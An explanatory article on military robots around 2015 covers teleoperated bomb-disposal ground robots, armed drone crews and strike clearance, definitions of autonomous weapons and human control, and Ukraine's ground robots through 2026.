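# Military robots in 2015 and the shift from human operators to algorithms in targeting

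## What counted as a military robot in 2015, and what human control means

A military robot is a machine that does a job for an armed force with nobody on board, either under remote control or by following preprogrammed instructions. The term has no fixed legal meaning. In 2015 people used it for tracked and wheeled ground vehicles, drones, guns that could find and follow a target automatically, and loitering munitions, which are small warhead-carrying aircraft that circle over an area and dive onto a target. Most of these machines were teleoperated, meaning that a person at a distance saw through the machine's sensors and controlled its movements. A few weapons, mainly defences against incoming missiles, could already fire without a person triggering the shot, and software had begun to suggest whom to watch or strike.

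Since then armed forces have used software for more of the work of finding and striking targets. How much this matters depends on which tasks the software does. A remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence.

### The machines and their numbers

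The Pentagon was the largest operator of unmanned aircraft, so its figures are a fair guide to scale. It had 10,964 of them in July 2013, according to an aviation press report, AIN's *Pentagon Issues 25-Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap*. Of these, 7,332 were Ravens, which a soldier launches by hand and which carry a camera and no weapon. Ravens alone made up about two thirds of the fleet, so most American military drones were small and unarmed. The Air Force had 112 Reapers, which are large drones that carry missiles and bombs, and 35 Global Hawks, which fly high and carry only sensors.

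The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) set aside about $5.3 billion for unmanned systems in 2015: $4.8 billion for aircraft, $410 million for vessels and $47 million for ground robots. The ground figure is misleadingly low because a separate fund for overseas operations paid to run those robots. The department's definition of a ground system included stationary machines, so a gun on a post could qualify. The roadmap covered the Switchblade, a small loitering munition, under weaponry.

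Much of this equipment reached the troops in a hurry. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by independent advisers to the Pentagon, traces most deployments to urgent wartime needs, above all countering roadside bombs and providing constant surveillance. Troops often first learned to use the machines in combat.

### The six steps of an attack

Breaking an attack into parts makes it easier to say what a person did and what a machine did. American doctrine does this with a standard targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) divides the cycle into six steps. Suppose a force is looking for a truck that launches rockets.

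1. Find. Sensors search the places where intelligence expects a target, and something turns up that deserves a closer look. Staff may pursue the truck at once, pass it to slower planning, keep watching it or discard it. They may also put it on the no-strike list.
2. Fix. Crews point more sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and where it is. They need a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike will last.
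3. Track. Crews keep the truck in view. If they lose it, they probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
4. Target. This is the decision. Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of restricted targets. They estimate the harm to people and things nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
5. Engage. The order goes to the unit that will fire, which has to receive and understand it. Checks on the identity of the target continue throughout the attack.
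6. Assess. Crews confirm whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise another attack.

The steps overlap, and one aircraft with both sensors and missiles can carry out all six with much less outside coordination. Planned strikes also follow these steps, though mostly to confirm decisions a staff has already made.

Arguments about human control focus on two critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it, which fall mainly under the fourth and fifth steps of the targeting cycle. But a commander can approve only the targets identified in earlier steps. If an analyst or a program mistakes a farmer's truck for a launcher at the second step, the commander at the fourth may have no reason to doubt the identification.

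### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a machine attacks a target only if a person approves that target or fires the weapon at it. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can stop it.

The American rules in force in 2015 made similar distinctions in different terms. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive called an autonomous weapon "human-supervised" if an operator could step in and end an attack before the damage became unacceptable, which corresponds to a human on the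 loop. The armed services could use human-supervised weapons without special high-level approval to defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets.

The semi-autonomous class is broad. Software may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and steer the weapon in the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The class even includes missiles that lock onto a target after launch. Their crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the chosen targets in view, but the missile could still hit something the operator did not choose.

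Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how large a "group" of targets may be. The Department of Defense's revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), gives examples: a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. Without that limit, an operator could "select" every tank of one type in a country and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous. The revision also changed the definition of target selection from the 2012 wording, the determination that a target "is to be engaged," to the identification of a target for engagement. The new definition could describe recognition, which software does well, whereas the old one described a decision.

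That matters because these definitions depend mostly on selection. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* distinguishes an autonomous weapon from a decision-support system by the weapon's ability to select targets without human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person who decides. The article also calls it striking how little attention diplomats have given to what selecting means.

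The 2012 directive also barred an armed drone that had lost its radio link from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The directive did not cover unarmed machines, so most of the 2015 fleet, including the Ravens, fell outside it.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

People operated American drones remotely in this period, but some functions were automated. The department's roadmap describes aircraft that followed preprogrammed instructions when the radio link failed. Most of the fleet could also land with very little human input, while a person supervised and could call the landing off. None of this automation applied to the use of weapons. Because a drone can fly its route, return and land by itself while a person makes every decision to fire, readers learn almost nothing from calling it "autonomous" or "not autonomous".

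The Defense Science Board had reached a similar view in 2012, from the side of engineering. The Pentagon had paid for many studies that sorted machines into numbered levels of autonomy, and the board recommended dropping them. A system can be at several levels at once, because software may be steering while a person operates the camera. The levels also drew attention to the computer and away from the way computer and operator work together. In their place the board proposed that designers state which mental tasks go to the person and which to the computer, and look at that division from three angles:

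- by rank, since the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a team and the commander of a mission each have different tasks that software could share
- by phase of the mission, since the division may change when the weather turns or a new target appears
- by what the whole system gains and loses, since software that gives more precise results in situations its designers understood can fail badly in others.

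The board thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, and it insisted that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". That is true of nearly any machine, and it is little reassurance if nobody supervises the moment of attack. The argument against levels of autonomy does not depend on this claim about supervision.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, apply the same idea to weapons, using the six steps. In their scheme, a useful definition states which of a weapon's functions are autonomous and how autonomous each one is. They worry much less about software that tracks a target a person has already identified than about software that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. The "find" step itself consists of gathering data, assessing it and flagging someone as hostile.

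Definitions that classify whole weapons as autonomous can be too broad or too narrow. The usual one, shared by the Pentagon and the Red Cross, covers radar-homing missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, all of which have existed for decades, although the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. In 2017 the British defence ministry used a stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

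Diplomats have kept close to the broad definition. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the expert group that meets under the UN convention on conventional weapons, describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person sets the target's parameters. The group's final wording of September 2026 adds the condition that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood still find this too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

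The table below sets out who did each step in 2015 for the main types of system, in their ordinary use.

| System type | Find | Fix | Track | Target (decide) | Engage | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal ground robot | Person | Person | Not needed | Person | Person, who places a charge by remote control | Person |
| Small unarmed drone | Person | Person | Person | Person elsewhere | Person, with another weapon | Person |
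| Armed drone | Person | Person | Person, with help from software | Person | Person | Person |
| Loitering munition flown by video | Person | Person | Person, with help from software | Person | Person | Person, with other sensors |
| Loitering munition that homes on radars | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person, afterwards |
| Border sentry gun with human approval | Software | Software and person | Software | Person | Person | Person |
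| Defensive gun on a ship or base, in automatic mode | Software | Software | Software | Software, while a person watches | Software, while a person watches | Software and person |
| Software that proposes targets | Software, for a person to review | Person | Person | Person | Person, with another weapon | Person |

Software filled the "decide" column in only two rows. The defensive gun had a human on the loop. People chose when and where to launch the radar-homing munition, but after launch it had a human out of the loop. Both weapons targeted objects with distinctive signatures, a fast incoming missile or a radar beam, which machines recognise far more reliably than they distinguish a fighter from a civilian. A weapon aimed at equipment can still kill people, since a radar may have a crew.

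### The law of war, and control that means something

Three rules of the law of war govern every step in that table. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian property, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out a strike to do what is feasible to spare civilians, by verifying the target, choosing less harmful means, warning people where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Distinction depends heavily on the find and fix steps and proportionality on the decision, while precautions continue to apply until the weapon lands. Proportionality is the hardest of the three to delegate to a machine,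 because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit and the military advantage changes with the course of the battle.

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have enough information, time and power over each attack to be responsible for it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that without such control over weapons, there can be no meaningful responsibility or accountability. Governments have preferred softer phrases. The 2012 American directive asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open what is appropriate. The UN experts' text of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch notes in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that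 the final version dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which bore most directly on what a person can know about a weapon before using it. Washington sought flexibility on human judgment even though the text is not binding, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

Whether a weapon meets this demand does not depend only on which of the three loop terms describes it. An operator who approves a strike after looking at a coordinate on a screen for a few seconds is in the loop, but has neither the time nor the information to judge the strike. A supervisor with a stop button has little power if the gun finishes its burst before a person can react. Control is especially difficult when nobody can recall the weapon after launch. Anews notes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly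 what it will strike, or when and where. A commander can reduce that uncertainty by launching the weapon for a short time over a stretch of empty sea. One of the main disagreements among governments and campaigners is whether control over where and when a weapon operates can replace control over each attack.

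## Ground robots: remote driving by a soldier nearby

In 2015 a military drone could fly a preprogrammed route and land with little help, but a ground robot could barely get around unless a soldier drove it. Bedell's *Small Ground Robots Effectiveness and Acquisition Strategy* describes all the robots that American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan as teleoperated. The operator was a soldier, usually close by. Most of the robots searched for bombs or looked into places where soldiers did not want to go first.

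### The control loop

Suppose a patrol sees a suspicious bag beside a road. The soldiers stop well short of it and one of them sends a robot ahead. The robot's cameras film the ground in front of it, and a radio sends the pictures, sound and status messages to a control unit, which may be a suitcase console or a rugged laptop with a handheld controller like a video game's. The operator studies the screen and judges whether the bag is rubbish or a bomb. When the operator pushes the joystick, the control unit radios a command to the robot, and motors turn its tracks or bend its arm. The operator sees the result on the screen before sending the next command. If the bag holds a bomb, the operator can use the robot's gripper to take it apart or to place an explosive charge beside it.

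Software did a few small jobs inside this loop. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office bought robots for the US Army and Marine Corps. Its *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011) describes an upgrade that let an operator steer the gripper while software worked out the angle of each joint in the arm. *Pandora's Box* (Shay 2010), a paper for the Naval War College, gives the example of a robot that stops by itself four inches from a wall. Shay calls such a robot semi-autonomous, but the term here refers to its driving, not to semi-autonomous weapons or the choice of a target.

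Shay also explains why the operator had to be near. Signals between continents travel through a satellite 22,300 miles up, so the picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a robot moving at three feet per second, a slow walk, covers 18 inches in that time. If it turns a corner in a tunnel and meets a bomb, it hits the bomb before the order to stop arrives. Drone crews can tolerate the same delay because a drone has miles of clear air ahead of it. Local radio avoided the delay, but concrete, stone and steel weaken the signal. In a town, the operator therefore had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, farther from the bomb but still in the fighting.

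Live video made the radio problem worse. Video needs a wide channel, which higher frequencies offer, but they have a shorter range. A small robot's aerial also sits so low that reflected signals interfere with one another. American troops carried jammers to block the signals that set off roadside bombs, and these disrupted the robots too, so the project office had to move many of the robots to new frequencies.

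When the link failed, the robot stopped. This was sensible for an unarmed machine, but it could leave the robot stranded beside a bomb. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office warned that the operator might then have to go into danger to restore contact. Some robots could trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming and emits no radio signal for an enemy to detect. In 2011 the office was still only considering software to make a robot retrace its path after losing contact.

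Each robot also needed its own operator, who lost track of the surroundings while driving it by screen, so a unit near the enemy had to post a second soldier as a guard. In Bedell's computer simulation of infantry companies fighting in a district of Baghdad, companies with one robot per squad suffered 57% fewer casualties and killed 50% more of the enemy than identical companies without robots, but their operations took up to 40% longer. A simulation is weaker evidence than combat records, but the delay is easy to believe because the squad has to wait while the robot goes ahead and its operator looks around.

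### PackBot, TALON, MARCbot and Dragon Runner

The PackBot and the TALON ran on tracks and had arms that could handle bombs. The MARCbot and the original Dragon Runner ran on wheels and were used mainly for observation.

| Robot | Runs on | Weight without control unit | Equipment | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackBot | Tracks | 53 to 68 lb (24 to 31 kg) | Zoom camera, arm with gripper, optional explosives detector | Inspecting and clearing suspected bombs, scouting caves and buildings |
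| TALON | Tracks | 115 to 168 lb (52 to 76 kg), depending on version | Several cameras, two-stage arm with gripper | Bomb disposal, clearing roads ahead of convoys |
| MARCbot | Wheels | 32 to 35 lb (about 15 kg) | Camera on a raised arm, no gripper | Checking whether a suspicious object is a bomb |
| Dragon Runner | Wheels | About 20 lb (9 kg) | Tilting camera, microphone, motion sensor | Looking round corners and into buildings |

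The robots were slow, with top speeds of 5.8 miles per hour for the PackBot, 5.2 for the TALON and 5 for the MARCbot. Marine Corps figures from 2009 in Miller's *USMC Ground Robotics Current and Desired Future Capabilities* put the control range at up to 300 metres for the MARCbot and the bomb-disposal PackBot, and up to 1,000 metres for a lighter PackBot. These ranges assume a clear line of sight, and walls cut them drastically.

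The robots did different jobs largely because of their prices. A PackBot or a TALON cost about $155,000, while a MARCbot cost $19,000. An ordinary patrol could therefore have its own MARCbot and use it to rule out false alarms without waiting for a bomb-disposal team and its more expensive robot. If the camera showed a bomb, the patrol still needed the team, because a MARCbot could not lift anything.

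The Dragon Runner was small enough for a soldier to throw over a fence or through a window, and it worked whichever way up it landed. It could also sit still and alert its operator when it detected movement up to 30 feet away. Britain ordered about 100 in 2010 for its bomb-disposal teams in Afghanistan, so the same model could serve for both reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

### Counting the American fleet

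The US Army bought more than 7,000 of these small robots in ten years, according to *More ground robots to serve alongside Soldiers soon* (Vergun, 2015), an article from the Army's news service. The Army bought them quickly, with war funds, from several makers whose parts were not interchangeable. A year earlier, the same service's *Smarter ground robots partnering with Soldiers* (Vergun, 2014) gave more than 7,000 as the number deployed, not the number bought. It reported that Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, said the number of robots in Iraq and Afghanistan had grown from 162 in 2004 to more than 7,000 "currently deployed overseas".

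The 7,000 almost certainly counts purchases. *UGVs in the Fight* (Thompson, 2011), a briefing by the head of the project office, shows the same series rising from 162 systems in 2004 to 7,000 in 2009–2010, but it lists only about 2,930 robots then in combat: some 1,100 PackBots, 1,000 TALONs, 400 of a smaller bomb-disposal robot, 350 MARCbots and a few dozen others. In September 2013, *Army Unmanned Ground Systems* (Hatfield, 2013) set out a plan to keep 2,700 robots and get rid of 2,469 older ones, a total of about 5,170. The Army could not have had 7,000 abroad in 2014 if it owned about 5,170 the year before. *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018) also quotes an Army project manager who gives 7,000 as the number purchased over more than a decade. Bedell's figure of well over 10,000 covers every ground robot the American military had sent to the two wars.

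The plan to discard nearly half the fleet therefore dates from 2013, although the Army was still sorting through the robots in 2015. By then the enemy had destroyed some 800 of them, and repair shops had returned thousands to service (Skinner, 2015, *AUVSI 2015*). The Army's programme manager for ground robots told delegates at an exhibition in Atlanta that each of these robots represented a soldier who was not killed or injured. The robots surely saved lives, but counting one soldier spared for each robot lost is too generous, because troops sent robots into places where they would not have sent a person. By 2013 soldiers would no longer do some jobs, such as scouting tunnels, without one.

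### SWORDS, MAARS and the trouble with guns

The operator of an armed ground robot also controls its weapon. Some American troops in Iraq improvised such a robot by strapping a mine to a MARCbot, which was not designed to be used as a weapon (Fortune, 2016). They sent it ahead where they suspected an ambush, and if its camera showed an insurgent, the operator set off the mine.

SWORDS was the official version, a TALON with a light machine gun. The operator aimed through the robot's cameras and fired by remote control. Its developers told the Los Angeles Times (*Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*) that a soldier who could normally hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a nickel with SWORDS, because the gun sat on a stable platform and fired electronically. In 2004 officials expected it to enter combat early the next year. Three of the robots reached Iraq in June 2007, but Shay found that the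 Army stopped the trial before they fired a shot.

In Iraq the Army put the robots behind sandbags and ordered their users to keep them in fixed positions, partly because of "involuntary movements", according to the magazine article *Gun-toting robots*. Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said the turret had moved without a command, the trade magazine National Defense reported. The gun had never fired by itself, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it". The manufacturer told Gizmodo that there had been only three such movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one, a broken solder joint caused another, and in the third a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill.

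These two accounts are compatible. The faults were mechanical and ordinary, and the maker had repaired the wiring. But a person in the loop has control only if the machine does only what that person commands, and soldiers standing near a machine gun had reason to worry about a turret that had once turned by itself. Keeping the robots in fixed positions then defeated most of their purpose. One interviewee asked National Defense why, if a mobile weapon could not move, the Army did not just put it on a tripod. Units also could not train properly with only three robots, so nobody could work out the tactics that might have restored confidence.

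The successor, MAARS, was larger, at about 370 pounds, and carried a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. An operator could control it from 800 to 1,000 metres away. It took part in Army firing trials at Fort Benning in October 2013, always with a human controller. In early 2015 the Marine Corps was still examining whether it wanted a similar robot. Marines found MAARS too small to ram a door and too big to move easily through tight corridors. Its bullets could also travel beyond the range of its sensors, so the operator might not know who was behind the target.

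Shay's objections would apply even to a robot that worked perfectly. The law of war requires soldiers to tell fighters from civilians and to spare anyone who is wounded or has surrendered. That was hard in Iraq and Afghanistan even for a soldier on the spot, and Shay argued that armed robots would make violations more likely and damage the effort to win over the population. The strongest argument for armed robots is the operator's safety. An operator who is not under fire can wait to see whether a figure in a doorway has a weapon, and Bedell thought the robots' "ability to shoot second" probably helped the simulated companies. Waiting helps only if the camera shows enough to tell. In 2011 the project office acknowledged that it had not fully resolved the safety and political consequences of arming robots, though engineers had put weapons on many of them.

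### The one-third goal

In 2000 Congress set a target that one third of American ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, but the Army fell well short. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reported that Shyu called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The wars had created an urgent demand for machines that could inspect bombs at walking pace. The thousands of small robots, such as the PackBot, did not help meet the target, which required large vehicles that could replace tanks or armoured carriers and keep up with an army.

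The Army had been developing such a vehicle, with an armoured 2.5-ton chassis and, in one version, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Laser sensors, radar, cameras and satellite positioning would let it drive partly by itself. According to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap Addendum* (2012), Army leaders decided in May 2011 that they would rather have a machine to carry equipment for foot soldiers. In July the Army cancelled the vehicle and its navigation system, after a comparison with other systems convinced it that progress "did not warrant continued investment". The addendum still describes the office as "poised to be the lead" in meeting the one-third goal, although by 2012 nothing in the office's programme could have met it in three years.

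In November 2010 the Secretary of the Navy set goals that were nearly as ambitious, as part of a plan for 2020. The Secretary asked for a section of armed robots in every Marine infantry battalion and for half of all Marine supply vehicles to be able to run without a driver, as Thompson (2012) told industry in *Robots in the Fight*. In 2015, halfway to that date, the Marines had no armed robot in regular service.

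### Why open country is harder than a road

By 2015 the Army had decided to automate its vehicles in small steps. In April of that year Scott Davis, the executive responsible for its ground robots, told an industry conference that the path to autonomy began with collision avoidance and lane keeping. In collision avoidance, a sensor measures the distance to whatever is ahead and software brakes if needed. In lane keeping, a camera finds the edges of the lane and software corrects the steering. Convoy following goes further, with a person driving the first truck while the trucks behind steer and brake themselves to stay on its path. The Army planned to add these abilities to existing trucks with a two-part kit. One part held the computer and was the same for every vehicle, and the other held the cables, sensors and motors for a particular model. Davis thought winning the trust of soldiers and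 testers mattered as much as the technology.

Lane keeping relies on a marked road, and convoy following relies on a human driver in front. Shyu said in 2014 that commercial self-driving cars did well on "well-defined roadways, where GPS maps are available". Army vehicles have to cross deserts, rocky hillsides and jungle, sometimes in snow or extreme heat, and an enemy may jam their signals or try to capture them.

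Driving software has to solve several problems, most of which a bomb-disposal operator handled by looking at a screen. Off-road, it has to judge whether the ground will support the vehicle. A laser sensor can register tall grass as a solid obstacle, though a truck could drive through it, and may not detect a ditch until the wheels are nearly in it. The software also has to notice people and predict where they will move, and the project office did not think its vehicles could yet do this well enough for a crowded street. It listed autonomy and obstacle detection together as its most pressing technical needs, including navigation without GPS.

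At the conference, an industry representative predicted that a fully autonomous off-road vehicle would take at least 30 years, until 2045 or later. Davis was more hopeful. He thought a rudimentary system could recognise markings or patterns in perhaps ten years, especially in open terrain.

### Ukraine's ground robots

The best test of these forecasts comes from Ukraine, whose army began experimenting with ground robots around late 2023. By then, small drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive any vehicle near the front, but infantry still needed food, ammunition and evacuation for the wounded. A low robot is much harder to spot than a truck and harder to jam than an aircraft, Kirichenko (2026) explains in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*.

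Ukraine's defence ministry planned to field 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026). That is over three times what the US Army bought in a decade. Ukrainian robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to ministry data in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment, so some of the growth may come from more thorough logging. But a fourfold rise in nine months is too large to come mostly from better logging, given how many robots the ministry was buying.

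Most of the missions were supply runs, and the ministry wants robots to do all supply work at the front. Robots also laid and cleared mines, scouted, launched drones, attacked Russian positions and evacuated casualties, though they accounted for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations.

People still did nearly all the driving. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes an operator who sees the ground through a camera mounted low on the robot, while a reconnaissance drone shows the scene from above. The drone's view makes up for one of the main weaknesses of older robots, whose operators saw only what was in front of the machine. Many Ukrainian robots also use Starlink, an internet service whose satellites orbit at a few hundred miles instead of 22,300. This largely removes the delay that Shay calculated and lets the operator sit much farther back.

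The most advanced case of self-driving came in autumn 2026, when a Ukrainian National Guard unit's robot drove nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator intervening, according to the soldiers' account in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to navigate and detect obstacles on the way. They said the software let operators watch for mines and ambushes instead of steering, and kept the robot going when Starlink or another link failed. Tying up operators and stopping when contact was lost had been two of the worst problems of the American robots.

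Davis's forecast of ten years for a rudimentary system was about right, and 20 kilometres in a war zone is arguably more than rudimentary. The 30-year forecast, for a vehicle that could cross country by itself, is still open, because the Ukrainian robot followed a route that people had chosen and measured beforehand. Shelling can change such a route overnight. But few people in 2015 would have expected this much progress in a third of the time, and the forecast now looks too cautious.

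People controlled the firing in the armed missions that Ukrainian units have described in detail. In late 2025 a robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, according to the Ukrainian army. It was remotely controlled, and soldiers serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. In September 2026 the Third Army Corps said its operators had fired grenade launchers from robots at Russian positions and then blown up the robots inside the fortifications. Russian channels reported a larger attack by 28 robots near Lyman and claimed that drones had destroyed them all, but by early November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the report. President Zelensky announced in April that robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered. Somebody watching through a camera evidently recognised the surrender, which bears on one of Shay's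 worries.

A supply robot with self-driving software can finish its delivery after losing contact with its operator. A robot armed with a remotely fired machine gun can also keep driving, but it cannot shoot until contact is restored, unless its makers also let software fire the gun.

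## Armed drones: how a remote crew flew, identified and fired

The best-known armed drones of 2015 were two American aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator, which carried two Hellfire missiles, and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. About 200 people, most of them on a different continent from the target, shared the work of watching, judging and acting on a drone mission. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot did the same work almost alone, a few dozen yards from the machine.

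### From the runway to the satellite link

A mission began at an airfield near the war, where a pilot and a sensor operator, who ran the cameras, inspected the aircraft and controlled its takeoff by direct radio. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* describes one such unit, which launched Predators against Islamic State from an undisclosed base in Southwest Asia.

The satellite delay made local crews necessary. A control signal took up to two seconds to reach a Reaper on another continent, according to a researcher who spent two years with British Reaper squadrons and described their work in The Conversation. Shay's figure of a quarter of a second covers only the trip through space, and encoding and relaying the signals probably took up most of the remaining time. A pilot who corrected for a gust two seconds late while landing would probably crash.

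Once the aircraft was in the air, a crew in the United States took control by satellite, often from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. At the end of the mission they gave control back to the local crew for landing. This exchange went wrong in November 2015, when a Reaper with a failed generator had to divert to a different local crew, who took control without calibrating their equipment for a Reaper, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and crashed. Local crews were still in use in August 2023, when one was operating a Reaper that crashed at an air base in Japan, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025).

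The delay also affected the cameras. In two seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves about 28 metres, so an operator who steered the camera by hand to where the car appeared would be pointing it at empty road. A person on foot moves just under three metres in that time, which can be enough to go through a door. Once the operator had marked a vehicle, tracking software on the aircraft kept the camera on it without waiting for the satellite.

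### Watching and identifying

For most of a flight the crew only watched. A Predator could stay in the air for about a day, so crews changed shifts while it flew. The pilot commanded the crew and spoke for it on the radio. In the same room, a mission intelligence coordinator exchanged typed messages with other units in military chat rooms. These units included video analysts, called screeners, who watched the same pictures at another base and reported what they saw, such as a woman, a child or a rifle. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) revealed that some analysts worked for private companies.

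Screeners could not talk to the troops on the ground. Their reports normally reached those troops only if the coordinator read them out and the pilot passed them on by radio.

| Person | Usual place | What that person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | United States | What to tell the troops by radio, and when to pull the trigger after clearance |
| Sensor operator | United States | Where the camera looked and where the laser pointed |
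| Mission intelligence coordinator | United States | What to tell the crew from the chat rooms, and how to answer |
| Safety observer, an off-duty pilot who joined before a strike | United States | Whether the crew was following the rules of engagement and the strike procedure |
| Video analysts | United States, at another base | What the video showed |
| Ground controller | With the troops or at a nearby command post | What to ask of the crew, and when to relay clearance or an order to abort |
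| Ground force commander | With the troops or at a command post | Whether the target was valid and the expected harm acceptable |
| Targeting specialist | Operations centre | How much harm the weapon would probably do to civilians |
| Military lawyer | Operations centre | What advice to give on the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| General | Higher headquarters | Whether to approve the strike |

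### Clearance, the shot and the damage

An Air Force article by Thompson, *Cleared hot*, describes two routes to a strike. For a deliberate strike, staff nominated the target in advance, and the regional air operations centre vetted it and checked the legal requirements. But most strikes by the wing at Creech were dynamic, meaning that the target turned up during the flight. Such a strike went as follows:

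1. The crew told the ground controller that they had found a valid target, or the controller directed them to one.
2. The controller took the request to the ground force commander.
3. The commander consulted a targeting specialist about harm to civilians and a military lawyer about the law of war.
4. If the commander judged the target valid and the expected harm acceptable, the commander asked the nearest general in the chain of command for approval.
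5. The controller then read the crew a "nine-line", a message with nine standard items about the attack, and cleared them to fire.
6. The pilot briefed the sensor operator, the crew ran through a checklist, and the pilot squeezed the trigger.
7. The sensor operator held a laser on the target, and the missile homed in on the laser spot.

The first five steps took anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. Crewed aircraft supporting ground troops followed the same procedure.

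The missile took about 30 seconds to arrive. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time, and a person walking covers about 40. Somebody outside the camera's view when the pilot fired could be at the point of impact when the missile landed. The controller could call off the attack even after launch, and the sensor operator would then move the laser to a place where the explosion would hurt nobody. The satellite delay made this impossible in the last second or two.

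Afterwards the crew, commanders and analysts studied the scene from above to assess the damage. They often saw relatives collecting the dead. The people who had identified the target therefore helped make the first assessment, using the same camera.

Thompson wrote for the wing's public affairs office, so the article describes the procedure when it works. It does not cover the secret strikes outside declared war zones. These included signature strikes, which targeted unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern linked with fighters. One of the secret strikes, in January 2015, killed two hostages.

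A few other states used armed drones that year. British crews in Nevada and at a base in England flew Reapers over Iraq and Syria. Israel had used armed drones for years without admitting it. Pakistan carried out its first strike with its own drone in September, and Iraq was using a Chinese model by December.

### About 200 people for one patrol

The Air Force counted its drone force in combat air patrols, each of which kept one aircraft over a target around the clock and generally required four. The staff list in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* adds up to 212 people. Launch and recovery took 63, including 55 maintenance staff. Another 54 worked at mission control, including ten pilots, ten sensor operators and ten coordinators. The largest group, 95 people, processed and analysed what the drone collected. Holder cites an estimate of 210 in *The centrality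 of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, while the Air Force gave a figure of about 170 in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*.

*The RPA Shortfall*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Hawk Carlisle told senators the number of patrols grew from seven in 2007 to 65 in 2015. Carlisle ran Air Combat Command, which supplied the crews. The magazine also reported that the Air Force had reached 18 patrols by November 2007, so the figure of seven, if it is correct, can only refer to early 2007. Even from 18, the number more than tripled by 2015.

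The Air Force did not have enough crews to keep up with demand for drone patrols. In January 2015 it was flying 65 patrols but could sustain only 55, as it acknowledged in *Air Force senior leadership addresses need to stabilize RPA enterprise* (2015). On 1 April it began cutting the number to 60. Colonel James Cluff, who commanded the wing at Creech, said the drone force "was approaching the breaking point", in Defense One's *Air Force Trims Drone Ops to Get Workforce ‘Healthy’* (2015). Cluff also said that more than 60 patrols were needed for the wars.

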